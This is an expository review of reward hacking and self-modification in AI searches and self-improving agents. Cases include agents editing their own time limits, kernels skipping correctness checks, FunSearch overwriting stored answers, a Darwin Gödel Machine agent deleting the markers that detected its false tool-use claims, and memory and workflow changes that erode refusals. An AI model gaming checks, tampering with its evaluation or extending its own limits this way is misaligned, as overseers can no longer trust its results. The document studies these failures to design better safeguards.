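Someone still has to understand what the theorem states. Suppose a search produces a file manager along with a proof that it never deletes a document, but the formal definition of "document" leaves out spreadsheets. The proof is valid, but the program could still delete spreadsheets. Such mistakes are easier to avoid when the statement is short. If people can define a harm precisely, a checked proof may protect them better than a reader who thinks they understand the program. Understanding the program matters most for harms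 that nobody has thought to define.

OpenAI's release of mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026 is a large example of output that people must both check and understand. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. The model was given its problems, so this was not an open-ended search. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had been formalised in Lean, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error. Specialists have to check the results that lack a formal proof. OpenAI had acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which concerned an earlier set of research problems, that correctness "is hard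 to establish without expert review".

Most of the work of understanding the results remains after formal checking. The release includes summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families. If a specialist needed a week to understand each family, one person would need about seven years to understand them all. OpenAI says the average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. It has promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding the results. An independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted had asked for such funding, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026). The group maintains that machine-written arguments do not remove the need for human understanding.

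### What legibility costs

The drawbacks of requiring legibility depend on when the designer applies the requirement. Schut and colleagues filtered concepts after AlphaZero had finished training, so the filtering did not weaken its play, but AlphaZero kept using everything they had failed to explain. A designer could instead admit only legible artifacts to the archive. This would keep the others out of use, but the search would also lose their descendants, some of which might have been useful and easy to understand. An overly strict criterion nearly stopped change in Soros and colleagues' simulated world, and a strict test of legibility could have the same effect.

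However, artifacts that people can understand are not always worse. For example, Picbreeder's original Crescent image came from a much simpler network than the automated copies that looked like it did. This is only one image, and a hard problem may have no simple solution.

None of the experiments described here runs the same search with and without a legibility requirement, so they cannot show how much the requirement reduces performance. Researchers could find out by forking a search and applying the requirement to half of the copies. All the copies should have the same total budget, including reviewers' time. The researchers would then compare scores on held-out tests and check how well people could predict what each artifact does.

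Suppose the unrestricted copies find 20 improvements on average, of which people understand five, and the restricted copies find 12, of which people understand 11. A laboratory that uses only the improvements its staff understand would get more than twice as many from the restricted search. A laboratory that uses anything that passes its tests would get eight fewer from the restricted search.

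## How searches exploit their own scoring

A search can fall for an exploit even if hardly any of its candidates contain one. Suppose each candidate independently has a probability $q$ of hitting a flaw in the scoring. The chance that at least one of $n$ candidates hits it is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is 0.1%, this chance is 9.5% for 100 candidates and 63% for 1,000. A candidate that hits the flaw gets an unusually high score, so the search keeps it and uses it as a parent, and its descendants usually inherit the exploit.

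Exploits therefore collect among the best results, so it makes sense to check the winning program first. If one program in 1,000 exploits the score and comes top, a random sample of 20 programs has only a 2% chance of including it.

A stronger search can have a higher $q$ for the same task. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeons of the game NetHack. Part of its reward came from a language model's assessment of progress. The agent passed the success check in 40% of attempts, an unprecedented rate, by staying on the first level and eating a monster that causes hallucinations, which sometimes make other monsters look like the Oracle. The check tested only whether the Oracle's image was next to the agent. Earlier algorithms had never found this trick, so a score that works with weak searches may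 fail with a strong one.

### Flawed scores, flawed tests and broken instructions

A flawed score rewards the wrong thing. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent rewarded with game points circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players and never finished the race. The game counted the points correctly, so the developer's remedy is to reward something other than points.

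A flawed test is meant to measure the right thing, but a candidate can pass the test without doing that thing. Finding the Oracle was a sensible goal for the NetHack agent, so the developer only needs to fix the check.

A system can also break an explicit instruction. Rewriting the score may not help then, because the designer has already said what the system must not do. The designer has to make the forbidden act impossible, or at least detect it.

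Dharna and colleagues similarly separate flawed objectives from flaws in the environment, but their examples show that the classification can depend on how the problem was fixed. In one case, agents in a StarCraft battle left the area where they had control, and the game's own competent program took over and fought for them. Dharna and colleagues count this as a flaw in the environment because the researchers fixed it by changing the boundary. They would have called it a flawed objective if the researchers had added a penalty instead.

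### Early cases from digital evolution

For years, researchers mostly told such stories to one another. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collected and fact-checked first-hand accounts. Dharna and colleagues retell one from a 2001 experiment by Wilke and colleagues on self-copying programs. To study how well the programs withstood mutations, the researchers wanted to block any mutation that sped up copying. They tested each mutant in isolation and discarded it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates eventually rose anyway, which is how the researchers noticed the problem. The programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's particular inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly elsewhere. This took no planning, since any mutant that happened to stop copying during the test survived it.

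The other case came from MAP-Elites, which was used to search for ways of moving a six-legged robot. It found one in which the robot flipped upside down and moved quickly without its feet ever touching the ground. This is a mild case, since the search was meant to find varied ways of moving and this was one of them. The assumption that a walking robot must use its feet was wrong.

Dharna and colleagues also describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular electrical wave, at 25,000 cycles per second. They deliberately left out the capacitors that would normally set the rhythm. The score rewarded any output at all, then the right frequency, then steadiness, all measured over 2 milliseconds. One circuit scored almost perfectly, and the researchers found that its frequency was fluctuating rapidly only when they checked the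 output with an oscilloscope. The circuit was a radio receiver. The tracks on its board acted as an aerial and picked up signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to score well.

### Exploiting novelty, variety and difficulty

Rewarding novelty instead of a fixed goal does not prevent exploits. While training an agent to play Pokémon Red, Whidden rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had already seen. The agent left the first room, as intended, but then stayed near animated water and flowers, where small changes on the screen kept earning the reward. Raising the threshold for what counted as new solved the problem. The robots that wandered outside Lehman and Stanley's maze exploited novelty in much the same way.

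A measure of variety can fail too. In the ACES system, one language model writes programming puzzles and another labels the skills each puzzle requires. The aim is to fill a MAP-Elites grid with every combination of skills. In a version that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that listed skills the code did not use. The labelling model repeated these claims, so most of the grid filled with mislabelled puzzles. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code.

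PAIRED's regret score, which rewards tasks that one agent (the antagonist) solves and another (the protagonist) cannot, has a similar weakness. Dharna and colleagues report that Dennis and colleagues tried PAIRED on a simulated robot, with an adversary that could change the resistance of the joints during an attempt. The adversary appeared to tell the two agents apart. It made the task easier for the antagonist and harder for the protagonist, which increased the measured regret without producing a useful task. The researchers never fully established how it told them apart. PAIRED's guarantee against impossible tasks did not apply here because it requires both agents to face the same task.

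### The AI Scientist and its time limit

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that proposes machine-learning experiments, writes and runs the code, and turns the results into papers. Each run had a time limit, which was two hours according to Dharna and colleagues. When experiments ran over, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In one case it changed the limit from two hours to four.

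The system also once wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of running processes grew until someone had to intervene. Another experiment saved a copy of its model after every update, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage. Both problems were easy to notice, and the developers say the attempts to extend the limit were too.

Extending the time limit gave an experiment more chance to finish, though it did not raise a score directly. The developers describe the limit as a setting in code that the system could edit, and they do not mention telling the system to leave it alone. The fault is therefore closer to a flaw in the test than to the system disobeying an instruction. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes a later research system whose coding agent can adjust the time limit, but only up to a fixed ceiling. This allows for slow experiments without letting the agent run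 them indefinitely.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combines a language model with evolutionary search to write faster kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. The search had to preserve each kernel's output while reducing its running time. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 401* that Sakana claimed some kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

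A Twitter user examined the kernels and found that some were bogus. Sakana then acknowledged that a memory flaw in its evaluation code had let some kernels skip the correctness check. The system had also exploited weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company apologised, said it had made the evaluation more robust and promised to revise the paper and its results.

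This test was flawed, since the developers wanted a fast and correct kernel. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab to a benchmark for such kernels, lists similar tricks. Some programs contain a new kernel but never call it. Others compute nothing and pass because the evaluation reads their output from reused memory, which may still hold an earlier answer.

A developer can sometimes detect a false speed-up without finding the exploit. If a kernel has to read 8 gigabytes from memory, and the processor can read 2,000 gigabytes a second, the kernel needs at least 4 milliseconds. A reported time of 0.1 milliseconds must be wrong. This check works only when the reported time is physically impossible, so it would probably miss a false speed-up of 20%.

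### Leaks in mathematical verifiers

Searches can exploit their scoring even in mathematics, where a program can check many answers exactly. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, most of which involved finding an object that maximizes or minimizes some quantity. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several. But they also observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up instead of finding a genuine solution.

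One source of these flaws was a condition that must hold everywhere but that the verifier checked only at certain points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the verifier tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

$$f(x) = -\sin^2(10\pi x)$$

passes, because it is zero at all eleven points. Everywhere else it is negative, and it reaches $-1$ halfway between them. Testing twice as many points would catch this function but not $-\sin^2(20\pi x)$.

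A verifier can close the gap if it also limits how steep the function may be. If the slope never exceeds $L$ and the points are a distance $h$ apart, no location is more than $h/2$ from a tested point. The function therefore cannot be negative anywhere if

$$f(x_i) \ge \frac{Lh}{2} \quad \text{at every tested point } x_i$$

This also rejects some valid functions, including any that touch zero at a tested point.

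AlphaEvolve usually needs only thousands of samples from a language model, far fewer than its predecessor FunSearch. But in the mode that Georgiev and colleagues mostly used, each sample is a search program that may try millions of constructions in the time allowed. A thousand such programs could try a billion constructions. If each construction had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of hitting a leak, the chance of at least one hit would again be 63%. Real searches are more likely to hit a leak, because they move towards whatever scores well.

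Some verifiers also relied on cheap language models, and AlphaEvolve exploited the models' unreliable answers. An exact proof avoids both problems. For one construction, Georgiev and colleagues used other AI systems to write a proof and translate it into Lean for automatic checking. The proof for a harder version of the same problem was too difficult to translate, so they had to check it by hand.

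FunSearch exploited its own evaluation code. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that some programs returned the wrong type of number or triggered unusual cases in the scoring. FunSearch also found the stored correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to one that was easier to match. Novikov thinks searches that write and run code are especially prone to such exploits because the code can interfere in many ways with whatever is checking it.

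### How the Darwin Gödel Machine improved

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a large improvement and, in a separate experiment, a clear exploit. The system starts with one coding agent, which can run commands and view or overwrite whole files. At each step, a language model reads the records of a task the parent agent failed and suggests a general improvement, which the parent then makes in a copy of its own code. The archive keeps every new agent that can still edit code.

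The chance that an agent becomes a parent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of benchmark tasks it solves and $n$ is the number of its children that can edit code. For an agent with no children, $w$ is 0.05 if it solves 20% of tasks and 0.5 if it solves 50%. An exploit that raised the measured score from 20% to 50% would therefore make an agent about ten times as likely to become a parent. After four working children, its weight would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. This slows the spread of an exploit but does not stop it, because each child that inherits the exploit starts with no children of its own.

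Over 80 steps, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The agents gained tools for viewing and editing parts of a file, and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. The search reached only 39.7% when it always picked the highest-scoring agent as the parent, and 23.0% when it kept only the latest working agent. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their parents, which helps explain why a varied archive was useful.

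An exploit could have produced some of this gain. The model that suggested improvements could see the benchmark's private tests, so it might have proposed storing the answers in the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and changes by hand and found no sign of this. They also tested the evolved agents with other language models and on another benchmark, Polyglot, which covers several programming languages:

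| Benchmark used in the search | Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

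The first row is the best evidence that the SWE-bench gain was mostly real, because stored SWE-bench answers could not double an agent's score on Polyglot. The evidence from the agent evolved on Polyglot is less convincing. Its Polyglot score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% with the model used in the search, but by only about one percentage point with the two Claude models. Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, which seems generous.

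### The agent that defeated its own check

In the separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce false claims of tool use. When the record of its work grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its supposed result without running anything. In one example, it reported that six software tests had passed, although it had never run them.

To detect imitated tool calls, the agent's code added special markers to the record whenever the agent really used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for avoiding false claims and, if it made none, up to one more for using tools every time it called the model. The final score was the average across the tasks, so the maximum was 2. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions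 from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

Over 150 steps, the search produced two notable agents. One of them, Agent 96, scored 1.67 without exploiting the check. Its lineage had improved the record of tool use and then tried several remedies, such as deleting claimed tool calls from the text when no call had been made. This partly solved the problem, but deleting false claims does not stop the model from making them.

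Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. Its last edit had removed the markers used to detect false claims from the record, so the check found none. The model could still invent tool results. Zhang and colleagues found the cause by looking at the edit. Anyone who chose an agent by score alone would have picked this one over the agent that had made real progress.

The check was flawed because it treated missing markers as a sign of honesty. A better one would first have confirmed that real tool calls still produced markers. But the edit also broke an explicit instruction, which did not happen with the radio circuit or the false speed-ups. The search rewarded the edit regardless of the model's intent, which is unclear. The new code still recorded each tool call, only in a different format, so the model may have been tidying the record rather than trying to defeat the check.

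Zhang and colleagues found that such exploits were more frequent when agents could see the checking functions, though they don't say by how much. Hiding the functions therefore seems sensible, but it didn't prevent agent 114's exploit. That agent could edit the code containing the markers, and the instruction to leave them alone may have revealed that they mattered. Selection can also favor programs that exploit a flaw in a test they can't read, as happened with the self-copying programs that stopped copying themselves while being tested.

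Moving the markers into code that the agent cannot change would have blocked this particular edit. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard for future systems, an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest. That part has to be protected from the agent's edits as well as hidden from it.

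## How often self-improving agents exploit their scores

Cases such as agent 114 show that a search can exploit its own score, but not how often. Two groups tried to measure this in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. One found possible violations in most of the changes that three self-improving systems made to themselves. The other reported that its agent exploited scores less often as it improved.

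### An audit of five systems

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examines the published records of five systems. A harness is the code around a language model that controls its tools, memory, search and checking. The Darwin Gödel Machine, ADAS and HyperAgents rewrite harness code, and HyperAgents can also change the procedure that proposes the rewrites. AFlow searches for better workflows, which are arrangements of model calls. The agents in ScientistOne, an automated research system, edit their own workspaces and some shared settings, but the system does not evolve its harness.

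The audit treats all the edits from one iteration as a unit and checks whether any of them breaks one of seven rules. A measurement must support the conclusion drawn from it, a record must match the event it describes, and each result must be credited to the correct source. The agent must follow the prescribed procedure, stay within its permissions, keep protected files intact, and include every required item. An edit can break a rule regardless of what the model intended or whether the edit raised the score. For example, a record that credits a correct score to the wrong version of an agent is a violation.

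A language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, did the auditing. To measure its accuracy, Wang and colleagues planted rule-breaking edits in real records and paired each with a harmless edit in the same place. Luna located 74.9% of the planted violations and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. A larger model found 86.7% of the violations but raised more false alarms and cost about 30 times as much.

| System | Iterations flagged | Findings per iteration | Findings in the final best agent | Harmless edits that would explain every finding |
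|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | – | 18 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 | 15 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 | 19 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 | 5 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 | 3 |

The last column is a rough check on false alarms. It divides the findings per iteration by 0.063, the rate at which Luna misjudged harmless planted edits. The result is the number of harmless edits each iteration would need for false alarms to produce all the findings, if Luna misjudged real edits equally often. That number is three for AFlow and 19 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, so false alarms are less likely to explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's whole rate. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted violations, and such misses make the measured rates too low. The rates cannot be corrected exactly because real edits have no verified labels and may be easier or harder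 to judge than planted ones.

Even a perfectly accurate audit would not prove that the scores were inflated. Nearly half of the findings about AFlow concern the source of a result, and the largest group for the Darwin Gödel Machine concerns record-keeping. The violations are more likely to have affected scores in HyperAgents, where 59% of findings concern the code that evaluates agents. But this breakdown is rough, because Luna assigned only about half of the planted violations it found to the right part of the harness. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents may also have really improved despite the system's high rate, since they did better on a second benchmark.

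In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some violations from the first ten iterations were still present in the final best agents after 80 to 100 iterations. They may not have helped those agents win. A new version inherits all of its parent's code unless an edit removes something, so a violation with no effect on the score can survive alongside a useful improvement. If violations did raise scores, winning lineages should contain more of them per edit than losing ones. Researchers could also test for this effect by removing the flagged edits from a final agent and rerunning it on tasks that the search never used.

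Violations that don't affect the score can still matter for safety. If an early edit makes the records unreliable, reviewers will have more trouble tracing later faults.

### AIDE² and its hidden score

AIDE², which Srikanth and colleagues built at the company Weco AI, runs one loop inside another. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a program within a fixed budget. It sees a public score for each attempt and finally submits one solution. The outer loop rewrites the research agent itself and grades each version by its average result on $m$ tasks:

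$$\text{grade} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_m}{m}$$

where $s_i$ is the private score of the agent's solution to task $i$, measured on data the agent never sees. A new version replaces the current one only if it has a higher grade. Suppose one agent tunes its solutions to the public data and scores 0.95 there but 0.40 on the private data, while another scores 0.80 and 0.75. The outer loop will prefer the second agent.

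In the longest run, 7 of the 99 rewrites passed this test, and together they raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the public score. A loop that used only the public score would have accepted them, although some may have scored higher by luck rather than by exploiting the score.

The private data is hidden from the inner agent, but the outer loop still selects on it and can therefore be misled by lucky grades. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate how many rewrites a loop would accept if none of them were any better than the original. If the errors in the grades are independent, the latest of $n$ equally good agents has a $1/n$ chance of having the highest grade so far. For a starting agent and 99 rewrites, the expected number of acceptances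 is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{100} \approx 4.2$$

AIDE²'s three runs accepted an average of 4.3 rewrites, so the number of accepted rewrites is almost no evidence of improvement. The comparison is approximate because rewrites that crashed received no grade and real errors may not be independent.

Better evidence comes from four benchmarks that played no part in the selection. On ALE-Bench, a set of optimisation problems from programming contests, the starting agent averaged 1,536 and the final one 1,790, with standard errors of 33 and 9. Many developers don't run such a test. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving and found that 60% reported results on tasks never used for selection. Only 22% reported separate evaluations for two or more complete runs.

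### The fall from 55% to 32%

Srikanth and colleagues measured exploitation on KernelBench, a benchmark for graphics-processor kernels. The agents saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then used the kernels to train real models. They counted a case as exploitation if the kernel was more than 2% faster by itself and then either lost over half of its speed-up during training or crashed. The 38 cases each paired a kernel with a type of model. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

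| Agent | Rate of exploitation | Cases out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 |
| Best agent after 47 rewrites | 39% | 15 |
| Final agent | 32% | 12 |
| Agent designed by people | 39% | 15 |

The final agent and the human-designed one differ by three cases. If both had the same true rate, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 63% of the time. The same calculation gives about 6% for the fall from 21 cases to 12, which is stronger but not conclusive evidence of a real decline. Both calculations treat the cases as independent, although some probably share a kernel.

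The rate also depends on how many kernels get faster, so an agent that never achieved a speed-up would have a rate of zero. A kernel can also lose its speed-up without any trick, for instance because it works well only on inputs of the size used in the isolated test. Weco AI built all four agents and designed the measurement, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Srikanth and colleagues did not select for less exploitation and cannot say which rewrites reduced it. One possible cause is that whenever the final agent prompts a model for code, it includes a reminder that hidden data will determine the score and a request for solutions that generalise.

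### Why the two results can both be true

The audit covered edits to the agents' own code, while the kernel test covered programs the agents wrote for someone else. An agent could keep misleading records about itself and still write kernels honestly. The audit did not include AIDE², and nobody has reported this kind of kernel test on the audited agents, so the two sets of percentages do not contradict each other.

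The definitions of exploitation also differ. In AIDE², the private scoring script for one task crashed whenever a single test failed. The final agent contains a small patch that lets the rest of the evaluation continue. Srikanth and colleagues describe this as a repair, and it may well have made the scores more accurate. Under the audit's rules, a reviewer could still flag it if the agent had no permission to change how its work was evaluated. The patch also shows that the agent could affect the scoring of that task, so the agent and scorer were not fully separated.

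Access to the scorer may explain part of the difference. AIDE²'s agents cannot change the rule for accepting new versions, and they never see the private data. HyperAgents can rewrite more of its own improvement process, and most of its findings concern evaluation. But ADAS has the highest rate, and its findings most often concern how agents run. The five systems differ in too many other ways for the audit to isolate the effect of access.

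Exploitation also varies with the task and the length of the search. An earlier study from Weco AI, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, counted an optimisation as an exploit if it improved the public result without improving the real one. By that definition, 73.8% of kernel optimisations and 46.8% of ALE-Bench optimisations were exploits. The share of kernel tasks with a public improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26 percentage points after 10 steps and by 58 after 100. AIDE²'s kernel test stopped after 20 steps, so its rates might be higher in a longer search.

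A direct comparison would be simple to design. Researchers could audit all 99 of AIDE²'s proposed rewrites under the seven rules, then give the kernel test to the final agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents.

### Longer programs and wider gaps

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied how the problem changes with the size of the task. Their benchmark contains 30 programming tasks, from a small parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can run visible tests, which mostly check one feature at a time. Held-out tests then check whether the features work together, as the written specification requires. The gap is

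$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests passed. A database program that passes every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones has a gap of 65 percentage points.

All the agents came close to passing every visible test, but their held-out scores varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and held-out scores grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000 lines. Length is still a poor predictor of the gap in any single run, since the fitted trend has an $R^2$ of only 0.21.

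Longer programs have fewer tests for their size, which may explain some of this trend. The short tasks average 53 visible tests and the long ones 54, although the long programs are about nine times as large. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, but it rose by 25 points on a compiler task and barely changed on several others. More tests seem to help when the agent could have written a better program but lacked the feedback to do so.

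Most of the gap that *SpecBench* calls a measure of reward hacking comes from bugs rather than deliberate exploits. When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found few exploits and far more cases where features worked individually but failed in combination. They also tested a compiler that a language model had written under continuous human supervision, using a different set of tests. Its gap was 14.5 points, mostly because it accepted invalid programs, a serious fault that can arise without cheating. Those other tests had never included invalid programs.

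A search can select an exploit even when exploits are rare. In one run, an early version was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search replaced it with a version that had memorised answers to the visible tests, passing 97% of those and none of the held-out ones. A search that selected on the held-out tests would have kept the real compiler.

### Evidence for safeguards

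Fairly good evidence supports held-out scoring. In both AIDE² and *SpecBench*, it would have changed which programs or agents were kept. But neither study ran the same search with and without held-out selection, so the size of the benefit over a full run is unknown.

Held-out data also does little good if the held-out grader makes the same mistakes as the one used in the search. Chen and colleagues express this as

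$$\text{measured gain} = \text{true gain} + \lambda\,(b_{\text{final}} - b_{\text{start}})$$

where $b$ is the search grader's bias in favour of an agent, and $\lambda$ is how strongly the held-out grader shares that bias. Suppose the search grader likes long answers, and by the end of the run it overrates the agent by 10 points more than at the start. If the held-out grader shares half of this bias, the agent appears to gain 5 points without improving at all. An executable check of the result can avoid this problem, but many open-ended tasks have no such check.

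Stricter rules for accepting new versions can reduce the influence of luck. Chen and colleagues describe REUSE, a rule by Sun and colleagues that limits the errors that build up when a loop makes many comparisons on the same data. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, up to 20.7% of the versions accepted by existing methods were not real improvements, while REUSE accepted no such versions. This direct comparison concerns noise, and an exploit that reliably raises the held-out score would still pass under REUSE.

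*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that tighter admission rules can also discard useful variants. All 16 evolved agents in the study had gained the ability to do some tasks and lost the ability to do others, so a rule based only on the average score can let real losses through.

Asking an agent to check its own work for exploits gave inconsistent results. In the earlier Weco AI study, the agent reviewed its recent attempts at different times, and any warning went into its later prompts. The table shows the share of optimisations that the researchers counted as exploits:

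| When the agent reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each significant public improvement | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps helped with kernels, but reviewing 10% or 20% did not. There is no obvious reason for this, and some of the differences may be chance. The last method had the lowest rate on KernelBench and the highest on ALE-Bench, so a developer could not assume it would help on a new task.

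Developers can also repair the test itself. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a process in which one AI agent attacks a benchmark's checker and another repairs it. Its evaluation on KernelBench draws on 15 kinds of exploit from public reports. An attack counts as successful only if it passes the correctness check with a reported speed-up of more than 12 times, so the evaluation would miss smaller false gains. An evaluation based on published exploits also cannot show how well a repaired test resists new ones.

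Other kernel benchmarks have included defences from the start. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) combines checks during execution with a language model's review of the code, and these rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%. The most common fault, in 259 kernels, was arithmetic less precise than the task required. These counts don't include any faults the checks missed. *CANN Bench* (2026) gives credit only when the evaluator can validate the output and attribute the measured time to the submitted kernel. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each kernel inside a complete AI framework, where a false result soon makes the model less accurate and hidden work still slows its responses. The main reason to expect these last two benchmarks to resist exploitation is their design. A stronger test would run the same search against the old and new versions of a benchmark, then compare how many of the winning kernels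 still worked in real use.

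## Whether safe behaviour lasts through self-modification

An agent can really improve at its task and still become less safe. Suppose a coding agent learns to solve more problems, but the notes it keeps as it learns also make it less likely to refuse requests for malware. Its benchmark score is accurate, and a held-out score would confirm the improvement. Neither score counts refusals, so nothing in the search preserves them.

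Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the word misevolution for cases where an agent's changes to itself lead to harmful or unwanted results that nobody intended. They tested changes to the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow. Higher percentages in the table are safer:

| What changes | What the test measured | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
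| Model | Safe responses | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Refusals to write harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools | Refusals to adopt software with hidden malicious code | – | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Workflow | Refusals to write harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

### Four routes to misevolution

The model row comes from Absolute-Zero, in which one model invents coding tasks, solves them and trains on the results. Shao and colleagues ran this training for 200 steps on two models and tested them every 10 steps. Safety declined gradually, and they note that this happens even when the training data contains nothing explicitly harmful. After practising computer use, a different agent carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused. A short round of safety training did not restore the original level of safety. Several of the models were base models, which usually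 have little safety training to lose, so the size of the decline may not be the same in commercial assistants.

In a test of the effects of memory, a coding agent worked through three rounds of software problems and summarised its strategies. With those summaries in its prompt, it refused far fewer requests for harmful code, and the share of those requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remedy was to tell the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide independently.

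Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory held past actions and the ratings they had received. One agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply, because reassurance had worked before. None of the models gave an unsafe response without the memory, but several leading models did so in more than 60% of cases with it. Because the researchers wrote the memories themselves, the test shows that such a history can mislead an agent, but not how often an agent would accumulate one. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, the agent's safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60, shortly after the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

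The tool experiments have no "before" figure, so they measure how often agents act unsafely rather than whether they have become less safe. In one, an agent could build a tool for a harmless task and then reuse it for a riskier one. For example, a tool that unpacks archives may work well until an archive contains a path to a system file. Eight models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Shao and colleagues propose scanning each new tool and having a model recheck it before reuse, but they did not test this. The figures in the table come from another experiment, with 371 samples of malicious code hidden in popular software projects. The best model refused 7.3% of them, or 69.0% when prompted to assess safety first. An agent that refused every project would score 100%, so a developer would also need to count refusals of clean projects.

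The workflow test used AFlow, which spent 20 rounds searching for a better way to solve coding problems. The winning workflow generates three answers and then selects among them. The selection step sometimes preferred a more detailed answer that was also more harmful. If each attempt refused independently 36.3% of the time, all three would refuse with probability

$$0.363^3 \approx 4.8\%$$

which is close to the measured 5.6%. Selection could therefore remove most refusals without any change to the model. Attempts at the same request tend to agree, however, so selection is probably not the whole explanation. Adding a safety instruction to the selection step recovered about a quarter of the lost refusals, as the remedy for memory also did.

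### Learning from harmless tasks

The memory result covers one coding agent, but *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models. The tests used memories collected only from harmless tasks and left the models' weights unchanged. On BrowserART, a set of harmful requests for agents that use a web browser, GPT-4o carried out 50% of the requests with these memories, up from 37%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried out 23%, up from 17%. The rate of harmful success rose in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark. When agents kept adding memories during use, the rate rose early and stayed above its starting level.

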